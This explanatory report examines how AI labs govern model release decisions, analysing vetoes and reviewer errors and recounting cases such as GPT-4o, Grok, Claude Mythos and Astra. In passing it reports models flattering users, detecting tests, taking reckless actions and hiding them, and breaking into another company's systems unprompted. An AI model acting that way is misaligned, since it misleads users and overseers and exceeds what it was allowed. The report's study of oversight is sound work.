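# Who inside an AI lab should shape its release decisions, and by what process

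## Who decides when an AI lab releases a model?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train large AI models and then decide whether to put them into use, which is called a deployment decision. A model can be deployed inside the lab, where employees and automated agents work with it (internal deployment), or to customers (release). Each of the three companies publishes a safety framework, a policy that specifies which safeguards a model must have, based on its dangerous capabilities, and who decides. The labs began writing these policies voluntarily, but California and the European Union now impose some requirements of their own.

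On paper, very few people make the release decision. At OpenAI it is the chief executive or a designee, and at Anthropic it is the chief executive and one other officer. Many others try to inform, persuade or overrule these decision-makers, but they can do so only while the release can still be changed.

### From training to monitoring

While a model is still in training, a lab can change the data, the behaviour it rewards or the security of the computers involved, or it can call off the run. Stopping delays the lab and costs it money, but customers lose nothing because they do not have the model yet. OpenAI stopped some of its training in the summer of 2026, after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that an upcoming model named Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical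 capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and that its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August.

OpenAI also gave working staff a role in halting activities. When its monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. By November, OpenAI was training models without an internet connection and could halt the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

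Labs usually deploy a model internally before releasing it, and some models are never released. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Those chats took place over eleven months, so internal use can be very large. During internal deployment, the lab can choose which employees get the model, which tools and passwords the model gets, and how closely to monitor it. The public cannot misuse a model it cannot reach, but the model may be writing the lab's code and helping to train and test its successors. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic names heavy use inside AI companies as the most likely near-term setting for sabotage by a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

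Testing happens throughout this process and is most intense before a launch. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires automated tests of every covered model's abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best tools available, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. They treat the result as a lower bound. If the results are unclear, they can add slower work, such as laboratory studies or red-teaming (attempts by experts to make the model do harm).

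OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model that significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route is High, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that opens a new kind of route to severe harm is Critical, and needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it had decided that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

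By this point, a lab has more control over who can use the model's capabilities than over the capabilities themselves. So staff also test the safeguards, which include the model's training to refuse, the monitors on users' requests, and the identity checks on customers. OpenAI's staff compile a Safeguards Report that covers each way severe harm could occur, the safeguards against it, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the remaining risk.

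The recommendation and the decision come next, while the lab can still change the date or conditions of the launch, or cancel it. A lab can begin with a small group of vetted customers, watch for abuse and then widen access. It can later narrow access or withdraw the model if it runs the model on its own computers, but it cannot take back the weights, the numbers that make up the model, once it has published them. Monitoring after launch lets a lab ban users and patch weaknesses, and sometimes leads it to return to earlier steps. OpenAI, for example, treats a significant change to an existing model, such as letting customers train it further, as a new deployment when the old tests no longer fit.

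A lab can also withhold a model that has not failed any test. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. In April, Anthropic (2026) had clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it saw fit, even where its policy did not require it.

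### Five voices and five powers

The safety team tests models for danger and recommends safeguards or a halt. Its members usually know a given model's risks better than anyone, and they work for the executives whose launch they may want to delay.

The board of directors oversees the company and can normally replace its chief executive. It may delegate safety oversight to a committee of its members. Directors hold the most formal power, but they depend on management for most of what they know about a model.

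Staff outside the safety team have no formal say over a launch, though the lab needs their work and they see things that never appear in reports. They can act together, through a petition or open letter, or alone, by reporting a concern inside the company or taking it outside.

An ethics council is a standing panel of insiders or outsiders that gives ethical or expert advice on products. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic includes such a council in its written release procedure.

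Outside assessors, who are not employees of the lab, test its models or review its own risk analysis. Embedded assessors do this from within the lab, with access close to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to include this arrangement, which Anthropic has begun to use.

These people can hold different powers over a launch. Advice is a view that the decision-maker hears and may ignore. A veto stops a release until its holder consents. A hold also stops a release, but lapses after a fixed time unless someone with more authority renews it. An override is a decision to proceed despite a recorded objection. Without that record, nobody could later ask why the lab went ahead despite the objection. Escalation means passing an objection to someone with more authority.

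A board's power to reverse a launch decision is easily confused with a veto, under which the launch can't go ahead until the board approves it. A board that can only reverse the decision has to find out about the problem, meet and act in time, and if it does nothing, the launch goes ahead.

### OpenAI

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders from several departments, makes recommendations about releases. Under Appendix B of OpenAI's framework, the group reviews the test results and the Safeguards Report, and then it can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones or different launch conditions. OpenAI asks it to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining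 risk.

This makes the group's power advisory and fairly weak. Appendix B states explicitly that leadership can decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot block a launch by delaying, which OpenAI calls a "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the members, for one-year terms, and the chair, who makes the final decision within the group.

The board sits above leadership. Its Safety and Security Committee gets "visibility into processes" and may review decisions and demand reports. Read literally, the appendix lets the full board, but not the committee, reverse a decision or impose a different course. The appendix doesn't show how independently the committee has used its powers.

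OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The document partly overlaps with the Preparedness Framework, which remains the "foundation" of OpenAI's own approach. It sets a lower threshold for severe harm, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It also covers more subjects, adding harmful manipulation and loss of control to weapons and hacking, and defines three tiers of capability for most of them.

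Its rule on release is firmer in tone than Appendix B. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further measures reduce it. OpenAI must also document why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. If it later has reasonable grounds to think the reasoning has been materially undermined for a model covered by the EU law, it reassesses the risk and updates its report on the model.

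For deployment governance, however, the document refers back to Appendix B, so the same people still judge whether the risk is acceptable. The one addition is in Europe, where the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the legal provider of the models there, exercise "systemic risk oversight". The document does not state whether that oversight would let them keep a model out of Europe against the parent company's wishes.

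### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic builds its procedure around a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Version 3.4 of its policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Internal experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The draft and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who implements the policy. These two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any deployment plans that depend on it. They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects directors.

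The board and the Trust ordinarily learn of the decision after the two officers have made it. But both must explicitly approve the Risk Report if marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to move forward. This is Anthropic's term for arguing that a lab's own models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, also highlights this exception.

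This is a real veto, and the only one over a decision to go ahead that OpenAI or Anthropic has given in writing to people outside management. Its reach is limited because Risk Reports do not come out with each new model and cover models already in public use, so the board and the Trust could be voting on a model customers have had for weeks. The Responsible Scaling Officer also decides how to interpret the policy, which presumably includes whether an argument about competitors played a "major" role. OpenAI allows itself a similar argument without such a vote. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided it says so publicly, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival.

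Between Risk Reports, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant deployment decisions. The company also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already publicly analysed.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model's risks are acceptably low. Under the February 2025 version, a model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels goes into general release only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" finds the safety case adequate. Google named three internal councils, including the AGI Safety Council, that might approve the plan for responding to such a model, but it didn't specify which council handles which case. In September 2025 it extended safety-case reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models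 with advanced AI-research abilities. These texts are older than Anthropic's, and the details may have changed since. As written, they give the decision to a committee, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic give it to named officers.

| Lab | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | What the lab publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | The board; its safety committee can review | Test results, safeguards for High models and reasons for deploying, with redactions |
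| Anthropic | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and Trust must also approve when marginal risk plays a major role | The policy names nobody, though the board keeps its general authority | Risk Reports every three to six months, system cards, some analyses of single models |
| Google DeepMind (2025 texts) | Staff who prepare the safety case | An "appropriate corporate governance body" | The framework names nobody | Model cards, and safety-framework reports for some models |

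### What the texts leave open

The most obvious gap is time, since OpenAI sets no minimum period for the Safety Advisory Group to study a model before launch and no deadline for leadership to respond to the group. It has a fast track for urgent risks, but no rule that stops a launch date from cutting short a slow, careful review. Anthropic does set deadlines, mostly for publication. When it uses outside reviewers, they receive the Risk Report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and they have 30 days to comment. The two officers have normally decided by then.

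OpenAI also leaves open what happens when leadership rejects a recommendation. The company documents the group's decision and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary. But leadership has no stated duty to answer the objection in writing, tell the board about it, or disclose it when publishing the reasons for deploying, so a director would have to know to ask about it. Anthropic does better here because it sends internal criticism of a Risk Report to the board and the Trust along with the decision. But its policy doesn't specify what happens when the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer disagree, so it is unclear whether the officer has a veto or only advises.

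A framework also does not guarantee that the team that produces the evidence stays in place. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The Safety Advisory Group's formal powers would be the same whether or not the team was disbanded.

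Labs' policies cover internal deployment unevenly. OpenAI's covers agents used only by its own staff if they represent a substantial advance in capability. But its table of thresholds lists safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use only in the hacking category; for a model with High ability in AI research, it lists only security controls. The Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use "in some cases", where the danger is that a model gets around oversight. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed, and to review later how it made the decision. Both come after the model is in use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on a review process before internal deployment, but the policy's own governance rules do not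 specify one.

Even a carefully defined trigger for outside review can be ambiguous. Anthropic must commission an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research. On 10 November 2026, the company said in a securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, put that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true. If so, the company has met the threshold but no released model has, and whether it must commission a review depends on whether the company's status or the model's counts.

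The labs can also rewrite the rules, and often do. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026, each of which needed its board's approval. OpenAI changes its Preparedness Framework the same way it decides on a launch, with the Safety Advisory Group making a recommendation and leadership deciding. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, and that it would halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards to match. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. On 18 August it had defined stricter security requirements but was still putting them in place, and it said it had yet to revise the framework.

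## How does adding a reviewer or a veto change the mistakes a lab makes?

A lab can make two kinds of mistake in a release decision: it can release a dangerous model (a miss), or block or delay an acceptable one (a false stop). Both are hard to spot afterwards, because a dangerous model may do no harm for months, and nobody learns how customers would have used a model they never got. A lab therefore has to work out in advance which mistakes a review process will tend to produce, rather than just count its mistakes and adjust.

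### Must everyone approve, or is one approval enough?

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of screening projects when every reviewer can make mistakes. In what the paper calls a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if both of two reviewers approve it. In a polyarchy, a project that one reviewer rejects goes to the other, and either can approve it. The hierarchy represents a bureaucracy, where an idea goes no further if the only ministry in charge rejects it. The polyarchy represents a market, where an inventor can take a rejected idea to another firm.

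Suppose two reviewers each independently approve a certain kind of project with probability p. A hierarchy, which requires both approvals, accepts it with probability p². A polyarchy, which requires only one, accepts it with probability 2p − p². The difference, 2p(1 − p), is positive unless p is 0 or 1, so requiring both approvals lets through fewer bad projects but also stops more good ones.

That difference is also the probability that the two reviewers disagree. When they agree, both rules give the same result, so the choice of rule only affects projects with split verdicts. Under the test in Sah and Stiglitz's 1985 draft, those projects should be accepted if they are worth more than they cost on average, and rejected otherwise.

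The draft also shows that requiring everyone's approval is equivalent to letting anyone veto, as long as communication takes no time or effort. Communication in a lab takes both, so the two rules can differ when a reviewer runs out of time. A veto also differs from a board's power to reverse a launch.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer independently blocks 70% of dangerous releases and 10% of acceptable ones. A lab with one reviewer then lets through 30% of dangerous releases and wrongly blocks 10% of acceptable ones.

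If three such reviewers each have a veto, a dangerous release gets through only when all three fail to block it, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time. But an acceptable release needs all three approvals, which it gets 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the time, so the lab stops the other 27.1%. If a majority decides instead, the lab stops only 2.8% of acceptable releases but lets through 21.6% of dangerous ones.

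To choose between these rules, the lab needs to know how common dangerous releases are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose 5% of proposed releases are dangerous and a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false stop. If the harm from one false stop counts as 1, the expected harm per proposed release is 5 times the miss rate plus 0.95 times the false-stop rate. Without review, every dangerous release is missed and the expected harm is 5.

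| Who can stop a release | Misses | False stops | Expected cost | Misses with a shared blind spot | Expected cost with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One veto holder | 30% | 10% | 1.60 | 30% | 1.60 |
| Any of two | 9% | 19% | 0.63 | 21.3% | 1.24 |
| Any of three | 2.7% | 27.1% | 0.39 | 20.2% | 1.27 |
| Any of four | 0.8% | 34.4% | 0.37 | 20.0% | 1.33 |
| Any of five | 0.2% | 41.0% | 0.40 | 20.0% | 1.39 |
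| A majority of three | 21.6% | 2.8% | 1.11 | 23.4% | 1.20 |

If the reviewers are independent (the first three columns of numbers), the first veto holder helps the most and the fourth helps very little. The fifth makes things worse, because she catches almost nothing that the other four miss but still blocks a tenth of the acceptable releases they pass.

The best number of veto holders depends heavily on how much worse a miss is assumed to be than a false stop. In this example, a second veto holder is worth adding once a miss is about 8 times as bad as a false stop. That threshold triples with each further veto holder, to about 24 for the third, 73 for the fourth and 220 for the fifth. So a lab that considers a miss 10 times as bad should have two veto holders, and a lab that considers it 1,000 times as bad should have six. The share of dangerous releases matters too. If it were 1% instead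 of 5%, a lab that considers a miss 100 times as bad should have two veto holders instead of four.

People inside and outside a lab may disagree about how bad a miss is compared with a false stop, even if they agree on all the evidence. A false stop mostly hurts the lab, which loses sales and ground to competitors, while much of the harm from a miss would fall on the public. An executive who counts only the company's losses will therefore want fewer vetoes than someone who counts everyone's.

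A lab can also choose a rule between majority and unanimity. If it takes any two of five independent reviewers to stop a release, misses are 3.1%, false stops are 8.1% and the expected loss is 0.23, which is lower than with any number of individual vetoes. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) studies such rules in general. It finds that as a committee grows, the best number of required approvals grows too, but by less than one per new member, and that a committee should require more approvals when more of the projects it reviews are bad.

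With enough reviewers who do better than chance, a lab could in theory make almost no mistakes of either kind. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) makes this point about reviewers in general and identifies the cost of reviewing as the obstacle. Reviewing in sequence reduces the number of reviews, since the first rejection ends the process, but it makes approved projects wait longest. A lab would avoid few reviews this way. With three veto holders in the example, a release would need 2.6 reviews on average instead of 3, because most releases are acceptable and go through all three.

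### Reviewers who share a blind spot

All of this assumes reviewers make mistakes independently. But reviewers within a lab often read the same test results, so a flawed test can mislead them all. For example, the testers may not have tried the attack that works, or the model may have detected the test and behaved well.

Suppose all the reviewers rely on the same test, and it fails to reveal the danger in 20% of dangerous cases. If each reviewer still catches 70% of dangerous releases overall, each must catch 87.5% of those the test reveals. Three veto holders then miss 20.2% of dangerous releases, compared with 2.7% if their errors were independent. Adding more veto holders can't bring the miss rate below 20%, or the expected loss below 1.00. If every reviewer has a veto, the expected loss is lowest with two reviewers, at 1.24. A majority vote of three does slightly better, at 1.20, because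 giving the third person a veto would mostly add false stops.

A third reviewer is much more useful if she has her own evidence. Suppose two veto holders rely on the shared test. If the third runs a separate test with the same 70% and 10% rates, misses fall to 6.4% and the expected cost falls to 0.58. If she also relies on the shared test, the expected cost is 1.27. Both panels have three veto holders and stop 27.1% of acceptable releases, so the whole improvement comes from the separate evidence.

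The example slightly overstates the drawbacks of shared tests because it treats false alarms as independent. If one faulty test alarms everyone at once, extra vetoes add fewer false stops than the table shows, though they still don't reveal the hidden danger.

Under both OpenAI's and Anthropic's written procedures, reviewers at each stage work largely from the same documents. The internal criticism that accompanies Anthropic's Risk Report helps to the extent that the critics looked at something the report's writers did not.

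### Reviewers who anticipate one another

So far we have assumed that each reviewer's error rates don't depend on the other reviewers. But someone who expects a colleague to check her work may check it less carefully herself. In their 1985 draft, Sah and Stiglitz let reviewers choose how strict to be, and those in the hierarchy set a lower bar because they knew that someone else had to approve too. In one case they solved, where a bad project loses as much as a good one earns, the polyarchy did better than the hierarchy when most projects were bad, which reversed an earlier conclusion. This result doesn't carry over directly to AI releases, because a dangerous release could do far more harm than an acceptable one earns, but it does show that requiring a second approval can make the first reviewer less strict.

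Feddersen and Pesendorfer found a subtler problem in 1998, when they modelled juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if the other eleven all vote to convict. She may reason that, in that case, the others found the evidence convincing, and so vote to convict despite her own doubts. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) summarises the model's result: unanimity leads juries to convict more innocent people and acquit more guilty ones.

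The same reasoning applies to a release that needs everyone's approval. In the worked example, a reviewer who sees a warning sign and knows nothing else should put the chance of danger at 27%. Given the assumed losses, she should block the release if that chance is above about 1%. With three independent veto holders, her objection matters only if the other two approve. Their approval lowers the chance to 3.9%, so she should still object. With five, the chance falls to 0.45% and she should approve, provided the other four have voted on their own evidence. But they may be reasoning the same way, each relying on checks that the others have stopped making.

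Sah and Stiglitz (1988) gave conditions under which strategic reviewers would still vote according to their own evidence, and the example meets those conditions. But they considered only reviewers who follow their evidence or vote against it, and left out the option that tempts the fifth veto holder, which is to approve whatever her evidence shows.

Coughlan defended unanimity by adding two features of real trials to the model. Jurors can talk before they vote, and a split jury leads to a mistrial instead of an acquittal. Under some conditions, jurors then vote honestly and unanimity does well. Labs have both features to some extent, since reviewers can discuss the evidence and a blocked model can be reviewed again after more tests. But Feddersen said in *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) that a unanimity rule "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought".

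### Information that only one reviewer has

Discussion should help most when each person knows something the others don't. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) tested this with groups of four university students, who chose among three fictional candidates for student president. Candidate A was the best, with eight positive traits to each rival's four. When every member read the full profiles, 83% of groups chose A.

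The experimenters gave other groups the same information in total, but showed each member all four of A's negative traits and only two of the eight positive ones. The members could have pooled all the information by talking, and the experimenters had warned them that their descriptions might differ. Only 18% of these groups chose A, and all seven that did had at least two members who had favoured A from the start. After the discussion, members remembered more points in favour of the winner, and they had all read most of those points beforehand.

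Experience doesn't seem to prevent this. Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, gave a similar task to 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations, in groups of three. About a fifth of the groups chose the best candidate, although all eight people who saw the complete profiles in a trial run had picked that candidate on their own. The board members were still satisfied with how they had decided. Some groups had to assign each member an option to argue for, or list pros and cons. These procedures made members feel they had weighed the arguments better, but did not improve their choices.

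Groups can choose badly even when their members want the same thing. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, the experimenters gave group members identical goals and paid them for good choices, but most groups still chose badly. Jarrett (2009) described a meta-analysis of 72 studies and 4,795 groups that found groups spend most of their time discussing what members already know. Groups did better when they treated the task as a problem with a correct answer than when they sought consensus.

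Early disagreement may help, though the evidence is mixed. Stasser and Titus expected it to, and split members' initial preferences in some groups between the two weaker candidates, but those groups did no better. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues later ran a larger experiment with 135 groups (*Group decision making in hidden profile situations*). Groups whose members disagreed at the start did better than groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference.

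Replacing some reviewers with AI agents would not necessarily solve the problem. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested 15 language models on 65 tasks of this kind. A single agent with all the information was right 80.7% of the time, while groups of agents who each held part of it were right 30.1% of the time. Larger groups did worse. Newer models are more capable than those tested, but in the study, how well a model did alone did not reliably predict how well it did in a group. A simple set of rules for sharing information helped substantially.

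These experiments give a lab a reason to collect each reviewer's evidence in writing before anyone states a preference. They also make it harder to choose how many reviewers it should take to stop a release. Letting any two of five stop it works well if all five can see the danger. If only the person who ran a test can see it, she needs either a veto or a way to convince a second reviewer, and groups are hard to convince with information that only one member has.

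### Formal and real authority

A veto is also of little use to someone who can't tell when to exercise it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each spend effort learning about possible projects. If the superior learns enough, she chooses the project she likes best. Otherwise she accepts the subordinate's proposal, so the subordinate has real authority. She accepts it because their interests partly overlap and an uninformed choice of her own could be much worse.

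Superiors are more likely to accept a proposal without checking it closely when they have too much to oversee or must decide quickly. The same is true when several superiors share the oversight, because each gains less from checking. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved and usually have to accept it as it stands. A lab's directors are in a similar position if they first hear about a model's risks days before its launch.

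Suppose that, in the worked example, one of three veto holders studies every release, while the other two study only a quarter of them and approve the rest unread. This rubber-stamping raises misses from 2.7% to 20.4%, even though all three still hold a veto. Conversely, a safety team with only an advisory role may in effect decide on releases if the chief executive trusts it and can't judge the evidence alone.

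Changing who has formal authority also affects what information people gather and share. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whom nobody can overrule works harder to gather information, because the effort is more likely to affect the outcome. By the same logic, a safety team that leadership regularly overrides may investigate less. A subordinate whose goals differ greatly from a superior's may also share less when the superior has the final say, for fear of how the superior will use the information. A board that gains a veto over launches might therefore hear less from executives who badly want to launch, unless it has its own source of evidence.

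### Bargaining and fatigue

Reviewers in a lab have different interests and negotiate, whereas Sah and Stiglitz's reviewers all want the same outcome and can only approve or reject. A safety team may agree to a launch in exchange for better monitoring or a smaller group of first customers, which can prevent both a miss and a false stop. Or it may drop its objections to one model to keep its influence over the next. Neither option exists in the worked example, where a release is either dangerous or acceptable.

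Reviewers also become more reluctant to object when most of their objections turn out to be wrong. Even in the example, where each reviewer is fairly good, only 27% of a reviewer's objections concern a dangerous release, because acceptable releases are so much more common. Executives will notice if a team often objects to releases that would have been fine. If three veto holders respond by each blocking only 50% of dangerous releases and 3% of acceptable ones, misses rise from 2.7% to 12.5%. False stops fall from 27.1% to 8.7%, but the expected loss still rises from 0.39 to 0.71.

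The harm from a false stop also varies, since a week of extra tests does less damage than a cancelled launch. If the lab cut that harm to a fifth of the original figure, the best number of independent veto holders in the example would rise from four to five.

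## Can a safety team stop a release?

Under the written rules at OpenAI and Anthropic, safety teams can only advise on releases. The rules don't show how much executives listen to that advice. Launches that someone inside the lab had reason to doubt are better evidence, and most of the well-documented cases are from OpenAI.

### GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The release was an early test of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had published in draft five months before. The Washington Post reported that July that safety staff had about a week to run the framework's tests because leaders had already set the launch date. It also reported that the company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one employee told the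 paper. A member of the preparedness team said that staff had completed the tests, but on a tight schedule. OpenAI denied cutting corners.

Nobody is known to have asked OpenAI to cancel the GPT-4o launch. The complaint was that the safety team had too little time to look for problems. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that a later analysis had found GPT-4o too persuasive by OpenAI's internal standards. OpenAI had rated persuasion a medium risk in its August 2024 system card, and its framework allowed the release of medium-risk models. So a slower review might have changed the model without blocking its release.

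A year later, some testers did have doubts before a launch. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's post of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Automated tests looked good overall, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy.

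But some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch thought the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about tone and style, and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had shared these doubts, and that people who tried the new version were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily.

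OpenAI relied on the numbers over its testers' concerns and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Users then posted many examples of absurd flattery, which led OpenAI to agree by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, build tests for sycophancy, and let some users volunteer to try models early.

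The testers were right this time, but OpenAI hasn't published how often testers feel the same way about updates that turn out fine. If that happens often, letting any one tester stop a launch would block many good updates. A short hold to investigate what felt off would have done little harm, since customers already had a working model.

OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss for more safety tests in the summer of 2025. It was the model's second delay in four weeks, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. Anyone would be able to download the model's weights, and OpenAI could not take them back once they were released, so chief executive Sam Altman wanted more time to review high-risk areas. OpenAI released the model on 5 August 2025. Altman announced the delay himself, and there is no public sign that the safety team had to overcome resistance.

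### Grok

At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, safety staff reportedly had much less influence. From late December 2025, users of Musk's social network X used xAI's chatbot Grok to undress or sexualise women, and in some cases children, in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children.

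The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that safety teams at X had repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. It also reported that xAI's own safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. CNN reported in January that Musk was unhappy about restrictions on Grok's image generator and that three staff members who worked on safety or model behaviour had recently left. These accounts rely heavily on unnamed sources. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had generated.

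Whatever the warnings contained, xAI put the feature on the market and restricted it only after a public outcry. On 9 January, X limited image generation to paying subscribers. Five days later, it said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. By then, regulators in several countries had begun to act.

xAI had a written rule. Its terms already prohibited users from sexualising children or making pornographic likenesses of people. But a rule about what customers may do doesn't give anyone inside the company the power to stop a launch. The case also suggests that an earlier scandal need not make a company cautious. In July 2025 Grok had praised Hitler on X, and xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, about a day later.

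### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it had decided not to offer to the public. The model could find serious flaws in software and write working attacks on them. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems first. These partners included Apple, according to MacRumors (2026), and US government agencies, according to *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal*.

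Anthropic wrote in its system card for the model that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. The company's leaders restricted the model because of its hacking abilities. The card doesn't describe a dispute in which safety staff wanted to restrict the model and others wanted to sell it, so the case shows that a lab can decline to release a model, but not that a safety team can force that decision.

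The system card also described a 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic set aside time for before letting staff use an early version of the model widely. It was the first time Anthropic had done this, and it did so because early signs of the model's abilities were worrying enough that it wanted to check the model would not damage the company's own systems. Wide internal use had to wait for the review, but a day is a short time to do one. Anthropic reported in the same card that early versions had sometimes taken reckless actions during testing and internal use, and in rare cases had appeared to hide what they had done.

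Restricting the model also had drawbacks. Steph Batalis, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, pointed out in *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* that it is harder to define a "legitimate" researcher outside US institutions, so scientists elsewhere may lose access for no good reason. In June Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos. Dianne Penn, the company's head of product management, called that release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

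### The delay of GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke into Hugging Face's systems on their own. In its research clusters, OpenAI then paused all work that let its most advanced models run code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then checked the remaining jobs one by one. Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference in early August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported.

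OpenAI had a separate concern about Astra, which had not taken part in the attack. On 6 August, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model has this ability if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

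OpenAI announced the finding the next day and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release.

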